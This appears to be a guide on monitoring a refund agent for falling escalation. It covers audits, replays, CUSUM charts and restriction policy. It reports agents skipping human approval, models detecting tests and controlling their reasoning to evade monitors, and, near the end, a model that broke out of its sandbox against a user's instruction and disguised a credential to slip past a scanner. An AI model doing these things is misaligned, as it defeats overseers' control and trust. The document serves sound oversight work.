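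Examining a model's internal activity does not yet solve the problem. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that they could tell tests from ordinary conversations by the internal activity of all six open models they examined. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of test awareness, and the internal activity barely predicted which answers would. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The symbol showed how the model had classified each prompt, but none of the three kinds of detector they tried could reliably recover that classification from the model's internal activity. The model marked 99.7% of questions from a multiple-choice exam and almost none of the tasks in two sets that required it to act as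 an agent. This suggests that tests resembling ordinary work are harder for models to spot, although the study used one model trained specifically to mark tests.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Donnelly et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then misbehaved more often in some planted scenarios. The paper also cites work on open models in which adding or removing stated awareness had at most small effects on the answers. This uncertainty is enough to weaken the evidence from a good test result. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of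 misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

The invented shop can make its seeded cases harder to recognise by building them from old requests with the names, dates and amounts changed. It should then compare recall on seeded cases with recall in the random audit, which uses real requests that the agent can't recognise as tests. If the agent escalates 19 of 20 seeded cases but its recall in the audit is near 50%, either it can tell seeded cases from real ones or the seeded cases are too easy, and the shop should rely on the audit figure.

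### Replaying the same work on the earlier version

In a version replay, the operator gives the same past requests to the earlier and current versions of the agent, stops each one at the point of decision, and compares what they do. If the shop replays all 10,000 requests from the first month, the earlier version should escalate about 1,200 and the current one about 500. If the current version escalates nothing that the earlier one settled alone, it has dropped about 700 escalations, and staff need to read only a sample of those.

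If the agent is avoiding oversight, 320 of the 700 dropped cases still need a person, because escalations of cases that need one fell from 720 to 400. If it has learned, at most 45 do. In a sample of 50 dropped cases, staff should find about 23 missed escalations under avoidance and no more than about three under learning. This check takes a quarter as much reading as the random audit, but it cannot reveal the 80 cases that both versions miss.

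Williams and colleagues tested whether replay could forecast how a new model would behave after release. They took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, cut each one off after a user's message, and generated the next reply with the new model. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they compared replay with OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts where they could. In those cases, replay predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Where rates changed less, assuming no change was usually more accurate than replay. A fall in escalations from 12% to 5% is a change by a factor of 2.4, which is well within the range where replay was accurate, but none of these forecasts concerned escalation.

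The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They measured those differences by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The invented shop should likewise replay its earlier agent on that agent's own conversations. If the agent escalated 12% of requests at the time but only 9% in the replay, the setup accounts for three percentage points. Kaplan calls this comparison of a model with itself a null test. When a comparison finds no change, he also asks for a statement of how large a change it could have missed.

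With an agent, the hardest part of a replay is restoring the world as it was. An order that was open in the first month may since have been refunded, and the replay must not refund it again. Developers at the bank Nubank simulate customer-service conversations with tools that return invented responses and have no real effects. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes the system, acknowledges that this leaves real side effects and lasting changes untested. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools for coding agents and gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and records of similar calls. When a second model was asked to pick the real run from each pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. When the first model lacked that material, the second chose the simulated run in only 11.6% of pairs.

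Replays can still look like tests to the agent. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model showed such awareness, Astra still received 57% fewer flags. Awareness that didn't appear in the reasoning could still have affected the result.

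The shop should also run the replay with the agent's reasoning turned down or off. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no different from those of a model trained on only correct advice until the harmful share passed three-quarters. With reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Operators often shorten reasoning to save money, so an agent that passes a replay may behave differently when its reasoning is shortened. Kaplan tested only two small models, and he changed them deliberately.

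### Changing the cost of asking

Low recall shows that the agent is not merely learning, but it could be overconfident rather than avoiding oversight, since either would lead it to keep cases it should hand over. To separate these causes, the operator can make asking more or less burdensome for the agent. For a random half of seeded requests, the invented shop could tell the agent that staff will answer within a minute and that handoffs do not affect its score. For the other half, the shop could say that a reply will take a day and will count as a delay.

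If the agent learned, its recall should stay near 90% in both halves. If it avoids oversight because asking lowers its score, its recall should be higher in the half where reviews cost less. If it is overconfident and ignores the cost of a review, it will miss about the same share of cases in both. The total number of escalations is less informative because, under the threshold rule, even a well-behaved agent should ask about fewer doubtful cases when reviews cost more. Refunds above the limit make a better test because the cost of a review doesn't affect who may approve them.

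If the agent asks no more often when the shop lowers the penalty for asking, it may still be avoiding oversight. The models that Wang and colleagues tested hardly responded to stated penalties, and an agent that learned to skip questions in training may keep doing so after the reason has gone. An increase in asking can also mislead. Pan describes support agents that are penalized for wrong answers but not for handing over, and argues that they come to hand over easy cases too. The shop should therefore check precision as well as recall when it lowers the penalty.

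### Introducing unfamiliar work

If an agent escalates less because it has learned its job, it should escalate more when the job changes. Suppose the example shop starts selling concert tickets, with refund rules that appear nowhere in the agent's instructions or memory, and prepares 200 test requests about them. In the first month, the agent escalated 30% of requests on subjects new to it. If its escalations have fallen only because it learned the old work, it should escalate about 60 of the 200. If it has become less willing to escalate anything, the number might be closer to 25.

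Replaying old requests cannot provide this information. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well replay works after a sudden change in what a model can do, and the same caution applies to a sudden change in its work. However, an agent may ask few questions about unfamiliar requests because it runs on a better model that can work out the ticket rules from general knowledge, so staff have to check its answers. Overconfidence and avoidance would both produce few questions and many errors, so this test is most useful when staff also change how burdensome it is to ask.

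### Where the fall is concentrated

Learning should reduce escalations most where the agent has seen many similar cases and received clear answers. It should reduce them less where errors are more serious, because the agent should need more confidence there to act without asking. Suppose 900 of the hypothetical agent's first 1,200 escalations concerned routine requests and 300 concerned high-stakes ones. If it later makes 220 routine and 280 high-stakes escalations, almost all of the decline is in routine work, as expected from learning. If it makes 375 and 125, both groups have fallen by 58%, and the agent seems to be asking less regardless of the stakes.

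This comparison uses records the shop already has, but it is only suggestive. An agent can learn to handle expensive cases too, and avoidance can begin with routine cases if they make up most of the agent's score. Breaking the figures down is still worthwhile, because in Kaplan's experiment a single score across all questions would have hidden a shift that was clear in particular kinds of behaviour.

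The shop needs to count refunds above the limit separately. The agent that learned misses only 45 cases a month, but if all 45 were above the limit, it would have escalated only 55 of the 100 refunds reserved for staff, and its overall recall would still be 90%. The shop can find every one of these misses by matching payments to approvals, so it does not need to sample these cases.

If the count falls short of 100, the shop can restate the limit in the agent's instructions and count again. OpenAI ran a similar comparison in simulated office tasks designed to tempt agents into mistakes. Written rules on when to seek confirmation cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. A large improvement suggests the agent did not know when to ask, while misses that remain after a clear instruction need another explanation. The shop should repeat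 the count some weeks later, in case the reminder only briefly outweighed the benefit of not asking.

The test also has to check that the agent waited for an answer. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises and found that it often tried to ask permission for certain actions (81%). But it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), and in some of those cases it had identified the messages as automated in its reasoning. A count of permission requests would have included these cases as escalations.

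### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a sentence such as "asking would delay the refund" would be useful evidence of why an agent kept a case instead of escalating it. Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the agent's reasoning and actions that it can see. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two conditions necessary for monitorability: whether a person can follow the written reasoning, and whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer. It does not measure faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects how the model reached its decision.

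A new model can be harder to monitor than the one before it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what the reasoning contains. One set of tests gave models instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (units of text slightly shorter than a word), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI says the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests that told it to, and that Astra broke fewer restrictions overall. Even so, the company concludes that it needs ways to audit alignment without relying on written reasoning.

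Most of the decline occurs because Astra writes less, and sometimes nothing at all. A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but for both models, monitors that could also read the reasoning did much better. The invented shop should therefore keep the reasoning and read it alongside the payment and approval records. One of OpenAI's tests shows why the records matter. The monitor had to determine whether an agent had obtained the confirmation it needed, and some apparent misses arose because the approval came in a later message that the monitor could not see.

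If the refund agent repeatedly mentions delay or its score in its reasoning before skipping a handoff, avoidance becomes much more likely. If it mentions neither, the shop learns little, because the agent may have left out the deciding factor or written no reasoning.

### Choosing among the tests

The shop can start with the refunds above the limit, since the payment records already contain the data it needs. If it can still run the earlier version, it can do the replay and 50 readings next. The random audit takes more work, but it is the only test that covers every kind of request and that the agent has no way to recognise. Once one of these tests has found misses, it is worth changing how easy it is to ask, because that helps to explain them.

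| Test | If the agent learned | If it avoids oversight | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of 200 unescalated cases | About 1 miss | About 8 misses | Reviewers' errors can outnumber real misses |
| 20 seeded cases that need a person | About 18 escalated | About 10 escalated | The agent may recognise them, and they cover only planned failures |
| Replay on the earlier version, reading 50 dropped escalations | At most about 3 needed a person | About 23 needed a person | Old records and tools are hard to restore, and cases both versions miss stay hidden |
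| Cheaper or dearer asking | Recall stays near 90% | Recall rises when asking is cheaper | A trained habit may not respond to the new cost |
| Unfamiliar work | Escalation returns to its early level for new subjects | Escalation stays low | A more capable or an overconfident agent also asks less |
| Routine against high-stakes cases | The fall is mostly in routine cases | High-stakes cases fall as well | Learning can reach high-stakes cases, and avoidance can start with routine ones |
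| Refunds above the limit | All 100 escalated | Fewer than 100 escalated | A misunderstood rule gives the same result |
| The agent's written reasoning | It cites facts that settle the case | It may cite delay or its score | The deciding factor may be missing from the text |

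## How large a fall should raise an alarm

Audits and replays take staff time, so the invented shop needs a rule for deciding when a fall in the escalation rate is worth investigating. A more sensitive rule signals a real fall sooner but also raises more false alarms. Statisticians measure both effects with the average run length, which is the average number of periods until the rule signals. It should be long while the rate stays at its baseline and short once the rate has dropped.

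### A control chart for one type of request

Suppose the invented shop receives 500 requests of one type each week, and the agent normally escalates 12% of them. Chance alone moves the weekly rate, with a standard error of

√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 500) = 1.45 percentage points

A control chart plots the rate each week and signals when it crosses a limit, usually set three standard errors from the baseline. With a baseline of 12% and a standard error of 1.45 percentage points, the lower limit is 12 − 3 × 1.45, or about 7.6%.

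The average run length of this chart is 1 divided by the chance of a signal in any one week. While the true rate stays at 12%, that chance is about 0.135%, so a false alarm comes about once in 740 weeks, or 14 years. If the true rate drops to 5%, the chart will almost certainly signal in the first week. But if it drops only to 10%, the weekly chance of a signal is about 4%, and the chart takes about 25 weeks on average to signal. By then, staff have received about 250 fewer cases than they would have at the old rate.

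The shop could raise the limit to two standard errors below the baseline, or 9.1%. The chart would detect a fall to 10% in about four weeks, but it would give a false alarm about every 44 weeks. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, warns that adding rules to a chart, such as signalling after several points on one side of the baseline, also greatly increases false alarms.

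### Adding up small shortfalls

The control chart tests each week separately, so it misses the evidence in a run of slightly low weeks. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the shortfalls across weeks. *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture course (Bourazas, 2026), derives it in two steps from a plain running total of each week's distance below the baseline.

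A plain total wanders further and further from zero even when nothing has changed, because chance differences pile up. The first step is therefore to subtract an allowance each week, which pulls the total down while the rate stays at 12%. The second is to reset the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, so that high weeks long ago cannot cancel out a later fall. In percentage points, the rule is:

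new total = max(0, old total + 12 − this week's rate − allowance)

The best allowance is half the fall the shop wants to detect. For a fall from 12% to 10%, that is one percentage point, so the total rises in weeks below 11% and shrinks in weeks above it. A weekly rate of about 11% (more precisely, 10.97% for yes-or-no outcomes) fits a true rate of 12% and a true rate of 10% equally well. The shop might set the alarm to go off when the total reaches five standard errors, or 7.3 percentage points.

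| Invented shop, week | Escalations out of 500 | Rate | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 10.4% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 48 | 9.6% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 56 | 11.2% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 46 | 9.2% | 3.6 |
| 5 | 50 | 10.0% | 4.6 |
| 6 | 44 | 8.8% | 6.8 |
| 7 | 53 | 10.6% | 7.2 |
| 8 | 47 | 9.4% | 8.8 (alarm) |

The weekly rate never comes near 7.6%, so the ordinary chart would not have raised an alarm. At a true rate of 10%, the total grows by an average of one point a week, and an alarm takes about 8 weeks on average, by a standard approximation that Bourazas gives. The same formula gives one false alarm in about 5,100 weeks, which is far stricter than most teams need. With the limit at 3.6 standard errors, false alarms would be about as rare as on the ordinary chart, and a fall to 10% would take about six weeks to detect, compared with 25 on the ordinary chart.

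The ordinary chart detects a large, sudden fall slightly faster than a CUSUM does, but it is much slower to detect a smaller one. In the textbook chapter's comparison, a shift of three standard errors takes 2.0 periods to detect on the ordinary chart and 2.6 on a CUSUM, while a shift of one standard error takes 44 periods on the ordinary chart and 10 on a CUSUM. Operators therefore often run both and accept false alarms from each.

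These figures assume that one week's result does not affect the next. Refund requests probably break that assumption, since a faulty batch of goods can produce similar complaints for a month. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM designed to give one false alarm in 200 periods gives one in 38 when the correlation between neighbouring periods is 0.5. The shop can check for this by running its rule over past weeks in which audits found no problem. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies a CUSUM and four other detectors to conversations with language models, and sets every limit this way, using only data without drift.

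### Fixed and rolling baselines

These figures assume that the 12% baseline is correct. AWS suggests collecting two to four weeks of data for a baseline. Four weeks of the invented shop's requests give a baseline with a standard error of 0.73 percentage points. If the measured baseline were 0.73 points too high, the CUSUM with the five-error limit would give a false alarm about every 97 weeks instead of every 5,100. If it were 0.73 points too low, a fall to 10% would take about 20 weeks to detect instead of 8. A small class of requests therefore needs a longer baseline period than AWS suggests.

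For agents that are still changing often, AWS recommends a baseline that rolls forward every week. Such a baseline can hide the decline the shop is looking for. Suppose the invented agent's rate falls steadily from 12% to 5% over 22 weeks, and the shop compares each week with the average of the previous four. The rate falls by 0.32 points a week, so that average is only about 0.8 points above the current rate. The chance of an alarm in any one week is roughly 1% or less, and the agent would most likely reach 5% without triggering one. A CUSUM with the same rolling baseline would do little better, because 0.8 points is less than its allowance.

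Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) prove in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* that if the baseline covers the last *w* periods, a lasting shift can raise the chance of an alarm only during the *w* periods after it begins, because the shifted behaviour then becomes the baseline. They also simulated five agents that answered questions and learned from one another, one of which began to give false answers. A chart with a rolling baseline signalled clearly when the false answers began abruptly. It mostly failed to signal when they built up to the same level over 800 steps, although the other agents' accuracy ended up lower than after the abrupt attack.

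In the same simulation, a fixed baseline had the opposite fault and raised repeated alarms as the agents learned legitimately. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and detect every slow adversary. They have not proved this, and their agents were much simpler than deployed ones. A shop also has information that their charts did not use, including its list of approved changes and audits of individual cases.

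With that information, a fixed baseline is workable if a named person revises it after approved changes. If the invented shop raises its refund limit from $200 to $500, fewer cases need approval and the old baseline no longer applies. The person should record what changed, who approved it and how much the rate should change, then audit escalation recall in the new period before adopting its rate. Without that audit, a rate already lowered by avoidance could become the new baseline. Helm and colleagues similarly warn that an adversary already active during the reference period influences the standard for judging its later behaviour.

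The original baseline should stay on the chart after each revision. Five revisions of 1.4 points each would take the rate from 12% to 5%, although every step is smaller than one week's standard error.

The shop also needs to revise the limits when the mix of requests changes, even if it standardises its rate. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, a study of charts for surgical results, found that the mix of patients can strongly affect false alarms even on charts that adjust for each patient's risk, and notes that the usual advice is to recalibrate the limits regularly. In the first weeks after a change, the shop can also start the CUSUM at half its limit instead of zero. In the textbook chapter's example, this cuts the time to detect a shift of one standard error from 10.4 periods to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms drops only from 465 periods to 430.

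### Tests that allow continuous checking

With a weekly chart, the shop makes one decision a week, but a dashboard may update after every request. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only for a single check, and each further check adds another chance of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) examined a common way of monitoring an AI judge, which repeats an ordinary test on a rolling window after each new observation. This method gave a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

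Tests that remain valid under continuous checking work like a bet. Suppose someone bets $1 against the claim that the invented agent still escalates at least 12% of requests. Each time the agent escalates, the stake shrinks by a factor of 0.10 ÷ 0.12, or 0.833. Each time it does not, the stake grows by a factor of 0.90 ÷ 0.88, or 1.023. If the true rate is 12%, the average factor is

0.12 × 0.833 + 0.88 × 1.023 = 1

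So the bet is fair at 12% and loses money on average at any higher rate. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, if the rate stays at 12% or higher, an alarm set at $20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off, however often anyone checks the stake. If the rate drops to 10% when the betting starts, the stake typically grows about 2.7-fold a week and reaches $20 in about three weeks.

But the stake shrinks while nothing is wrong. After 20 normal weeks almost nothing is left, and the bet would need about another 20 weeks just to recover. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by combining bets that start at different times, so evidence of a late change does not have to outweigh all the earlier evidence. If the shop starts a new $1 bet every week and raises an alarm when the bets together are worth $260, false alarms will be at least 260 weeks apart on average. The shop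 would detect a fall to 10% in about six weeks.

This is a weaker guarantee than a 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that the stronger guarantee often means a longer delay in detection. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) explains that the CUSUM is a special case of the same method. The general method has the advantage that its guarantee does not rely on a normal distribution or an approximation. It still requires the chance of escalating the next request to be at least 12%, whatever came before. A month of unusually easy requests would break that condition.

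Researchers have applied these ideas to language models. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) gives the same prompts to a baseline model and a current one, and a bet grows if their behaviour differs by more than a chosen tolerance. An operator could use this test when replaying old requests on two versions of an agent. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses a CUSUM within a single run, because each step looks normal when drift is slow. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for monitoring refusals and subgroup error rates in the same way, but presents no experiment.

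If a team uses an AI judge to decide which closed cases needed a person, an update to the judge's model by its provider can change measured recall even when the agent has not changed. To detect this, Li has the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled cases at regular intervals. Since those cases never change, any change in their scores must come from the judge. The method detected an unannounced version change in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the system under test.

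None of these studies tracked a deployed agent's escalation rate over months, so the delays calculated for the invented shop are theoretical.

### Many agents and many measures

If the invented shop ran 100 charts covering different agents, request types and measures, and each had a 0.135% chance of a false alarm per week, it would get a false alarm about every seven weeks. A simple remedy is to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of charts, as Li does. In the betting example, this raises the alarm level from $20 to $2,000. After a fall to 10%, the stake grows 2.7-fold a week, so the alarm would take a little under five weeks longer.

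The alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. This suits an operator that responds to each agent separately and can tolerate a few wasted investigations. However, the review *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) warns that some methods of this kind raise the alarm threshold over time, so a late change can take very long to detect. Newer methods limit errors relative to how long the operator has been monitoring.

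Pooling all the classes into one chart would avoid multiple alarms but can hide a decline in one class. The invented shop receives about 2,300 requests a week in total. If the agent's escalation rate halves from 12% to 6% in the class of 500 and stays at 12% elsewhere, the pooled rate falls only to 10.7%. An ordinary chart of the pooled rate would take about eight weeks to signal, whereas a chart of that class would probably signal in the first week. In Li's experiment, a monitor with a separate test for each topic detected a mild decline confined to one topic, but a pooled monitor never did, even when the strong judge scored 30% of the items.

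Separate charts need enough cases, though. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* stresses that fair comparisons between hospitals must allow for how many patients each one treats, and agents likewise handle different numbers of requests. For an agent with 100 requests a week, the lower limit is 2.2%, and the ordinary chart would take about ten years to detect a fall from 12% to 10%. With 50 requests a week, the limit is below zero, so the chart would never raise an alarm even if the agent stopped escalating.

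Percentage changes are misleading when escalations are rare. Suppose the shop's agent normally escalates two requests a month to change a customer's bank details. By chance alone, about one month in seven would have no escalations, which a dashboard would show as a 100% fall. Three months in a row without any would be much stronger evidence of a real change, since chance produces that only about once in 400 times. The shop can investigate sooner by checking whether customers made such requests and, if they did, how the agent handled each one. If they made none, the shop can use seeded cases to test whether the agent still escalates these requests.

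### Published thresholds

A post on tianpan.co gives benchmarks for escalation rates but no data to support them, and most of the pages it links to belong to vendors. It says that cost models for customer support often assume a rate of about 22%, and that healthy platforms fall between 15% and 30%. By that range, the hypothetical refund agent would already have been unhealthy at 12%. The post's advice to watch the slope over both a short and a long period is more useful, although it is meant for rising rates.

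Two recent research tools set precise thresholds, but both rest on limited evidence. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a drift detector for agents in production, reports a deviation when its score falls below −0.032, a value its developers chose using 100 synthetic prompts. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) uses a drift score with an alarm level of 0.20. In its test, an agent gradually shifted from safe tools towards borderline ones without setting off any enforcement rule, and the score crossed 0.20 about 126 steps after the drift began. A script made the agent's choices in place of a language model, so the result does not show how the threshold would perform with a real model.

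There appears to be no validated universal threshold for a fall in escalation, so an operator has to set its own threshold based on its volumes and costs. AWS gives no alarm level for the escalation rate, and the three-standard-error limit is a convention that doesn't account for how much harm a missed escalation does.

### Three triggers and how to set them

A single confirmed unauthorised action should raise an alarm. If the agent in the invented example pays one refund above the limit without approval, the shop doesn't need to test whether the number is unusual, because the permitted number is zero. "Confirmed" means somebody has ruled out the harmless explanations for a payment with no matching approval. How serious the harm could be determines which actions belong on the list and how often to check for them. If the shop compares payments with approvals daily, an agent making 250 unapproved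 refunds a month would make about eight before the next check. If it compares them monthly, the agent would make all 250.

The second trigger is escalation recall below a floor, which covers cases in which the agent lacked knowledge. The shop can set the floor from the loss it is willing to accept:

floor = 1 − acceptable monthly loss ÷ (cases that need a person × average cost of a miss)

Suppose 450 of the invented shop's requests need a person each month, and the shop will accept a monthly loss of $5,000 from missed escalations. If a missed escalation costs $50 on average, the agent must escalate at least 78% of those requests. If it costs $500, the floor rises to 98%.

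Recall is an estimate, so the shop also has to decide what to do when the estimated range includes the floor. The range from the audit that found eight misses, 35% to 71%, is below both floors, but the range from the audit that found one, 61% to nearly 100%, includes both. The shop might reasonably wait for the next audit if a miss costs $50, but if a miss costs $500, a range that includes the floor should be enough to raise the alarm.

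The third trigger is a sustained fall in the standardised escalation rate, which a CUSUM is suitable for detecting. This trigger can fire because the agent has learned, so it is a reason to measure recall rather than proof of avoidance. SAS, a maker of statistical software, lists among the main ways to design a CUSUM economic design, in which costs determine the chart's settings. For the class of 500 requests a week, suppose that investigating a false alarm costs $3,000, that a harmful fall from 12% to 10% happens once every two years on average, and that each of the ten escalations lost per week is a miss.

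| CUSUM limit, in standard errors | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to detect the fall | Yearly cost if a miss costs $50 | Yearly cost if a miss costs $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77 | 3.6 | $2,900 | $10,900 |
| 3 | 320 | 5.0 | $1,700 | $13,000 |
| 4 | 1,280 | 6.5 | $1,700 | $16,300 |
| 5 | 5,100 | 7.9 | $2,000 | $19,800 |

If a miss costs $50, a limit of three or four standard errors is cheapest. A limit of two is cheapest if a miss costs $500, even though the shop will investigate a false alarm about every year and a half. The figures are invented and the frequency of harmful falls is a guess, so the shop should try several values before choosing a limit. If the best limit changes little across those values, the guess does not matter much.

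## What to do after an alarm: review, restriction and retraining

After an alarm, the invented shop should usually find the cause before it changes anything, because different causes call for different responses. The exception is when the agent has taken an action that only a person may authorise. If the shop retrained its agent after every alarm, it would sometimes retrain a good agent when the alarm was caused by customers buying different goods. At other times it would leave in place the slow queue that had made asking a person pointless.

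### Restriction before diagnosis

If the agent has paid a refund above the limit without approval, the shop should stop it from paying more refunds, whatever the overall escalation rate. The shop can investigate the reason afterwards. Anthropic gives four explanations for a dangerous action by a coding agent: the agent is overeager to solve the problem, it misjudges what the action will affect, somebody has planted instructions in a file it reads, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic's defence in all four cases is to block the action.

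OpenAI applies a similar rule when it develops its most advanced models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The shop can restrict the agent narrowly if it knows how the agent skipped the check. For example, the payment tool could refuse any refund that brings the total refunded on an order above $200 unless staff have approved it. In the invented version where the agent skips the limit, this would send staff the 250 refunds a month that the agent had been paying without approval. Suspending the agent altogether would send them 9,500 more requests. But the narrow block isn't enough if the agent can still grant store credit, so if the shop isn't sure how else the agent can pay customers, it should suspend every kind of payment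 until it has checked.

The block also has to stop the action when a reviewer rejects it. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what the software can do next. The shop can test its gate by submitting a $450 refund from a test account, having staff refuse it, and confirming that no money is paid out.

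Before anyone edits the agent, the shop should save the agent's model version, instructions, stored memory and logs so that it can replay what happened. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends write-once storage for agent transcripts, which prevents even accidental edits before an investigation.

### Matching the response to the cause

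| What the tests point to | Response | Who decides | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work changed | Set a new baseline | The person who maintains the baseline | An audit finds that recall has held up on the new work |
| The agent became more competent | Record a decision to accept the lower rate | The manager responsible for refunds | Recall stays above its floor in later audits |
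| The agent is overconfident | Recalibrate its estimates | The technical team | Stated confidence matches results on audited cases |
| Its reward penalises asking | Change the reward | Whoever sets the agent's targets, with someone whose own targets do not depend on it | Recall rises and precision holds |
| The channel is slow or broken | Repair the channel | The manager of the staff queue | Test handoffs reach a person and get an answer in time |
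| The agent skipped an authority check | Restrict it immediately | Anyone on duty can restrict; the owner of the rule decides when to lift the restriction | The agent requests approval every time, and payments match approvals |

A decision to accept a lower rate needs a written record. Otherwise the next manager can't tell whether somebody examined the fall to 5% or merely got used to it. The record should state the request types audited, the recall measured and the date of the next audit. The decision should lapse when the shop changes the agent's model, since a new model may have a very different escalation threshold.

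Recalibration sometimes requires no change to the model. In the invented version where the agent overestimates its accuracy by 0.05, ordinary software can escalate every case where the agent's stated confidence is below 0.95, which restores the true threshold of 0.90. The 300 doubtful cases the agent had wrongly kept go back to staff, and the rise in the escalation rate from 9% to 12% is a sign that the repair worked. A single correction works only if the bias is similar across request types, so the shop should check each type separately.

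If the reward counts handoffs as failures, the simplest repair is to leave requests that require a person out of the agent's score, so that the agent gains nothing by keeping them. The shop could also penalise skipped handoffs. When it audited 1% of refunds, the penalty had to exceed the reward for 100 closed cases to outweigh the gain from skipping. If it now matches every large payment to an approval, it will detect nearly all skipped handoffs, and a penalty slightly above the reward for one closed case is enough. Payment records do not show when the agent should have asked about a doubtful refund within the limit, so the shop should stop lowering the agent's score for asking.

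If the agent is asking fewer questions because the queue is slow, the shop may have to hire more staff or stop sending staff questions that don't need a person. It should also delete any notes in the agent's stored memory saying that asking leads to delay.

### Restoring permissions

Restoring an agent's permissions should require more approval than restricting them. One person on duty should be able to impose a restriction, because a mistaken one wastes only some staff time. If a restriction is wrongly lifted, the agent can repeat the original harm, and the manager who wants the backlog cleared has a reason to lift it early. At least one person who does not benefit from faster refunds should therefore have to agree before it is lifted.

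AI developers have begun to set out such arrangements for their own models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before its public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. The company's September guidelines for training list the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers, according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to object does not rest with one level of management.

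A more capable model doesn't automatically justify wider permissions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, however capable it is. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without counting evidence from one class towards another. Even if the hypothetical refund agent has handled thousands of small refunds well, that is weak evidence that it will ask before paying a large one.

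By the formula for audits, the shop needs 299 large refund requests in a row without an attempt to skip approval to be 95% confident that the agent tries this in no more than about 1% of them. At 400 such requests a month, that takes about three weeks. The payment block stays on meanwhile, so a failed attempt does no harm, but the shop should still record it and restart the count. thezvi criticizes OpenAI's guidelines on a similar point. He thinks they should treat an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it.

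After 299 clean cases, the shop can end the daily checks and let the agent prepare large refunds again. A person still has to approve each of these refunds. Jarmak similarly makes the minimum level of approval permanent.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, gives the most detailed public example of this sequence. The company had given some employees access to a general-purpose model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model often kept trying to get past the edge of its sandbox, where earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user.

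In one internal test, the user told the model to post its results only to the company's messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit them to a public code repository. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then published the results. In another case, a scanner detected a credential and blocked the model, which then disguised the credential so the scanner would not recognise it. The model openly described this purpose to the user and in its written reasoning.

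Neither the existing tests nor the approval of individual actions had been enough. OpenAI points out that each step in a long run can look acceptable even if the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. It paused internal access and made four changes:

- It built new tests from the failures it had observed.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, after finding that its models became worse at this as runs grew longer.
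- It added a monitor that reads the whole run so far and can pause the session and alert the user, who may resume it after checking.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done and when the monitor had stepped in.

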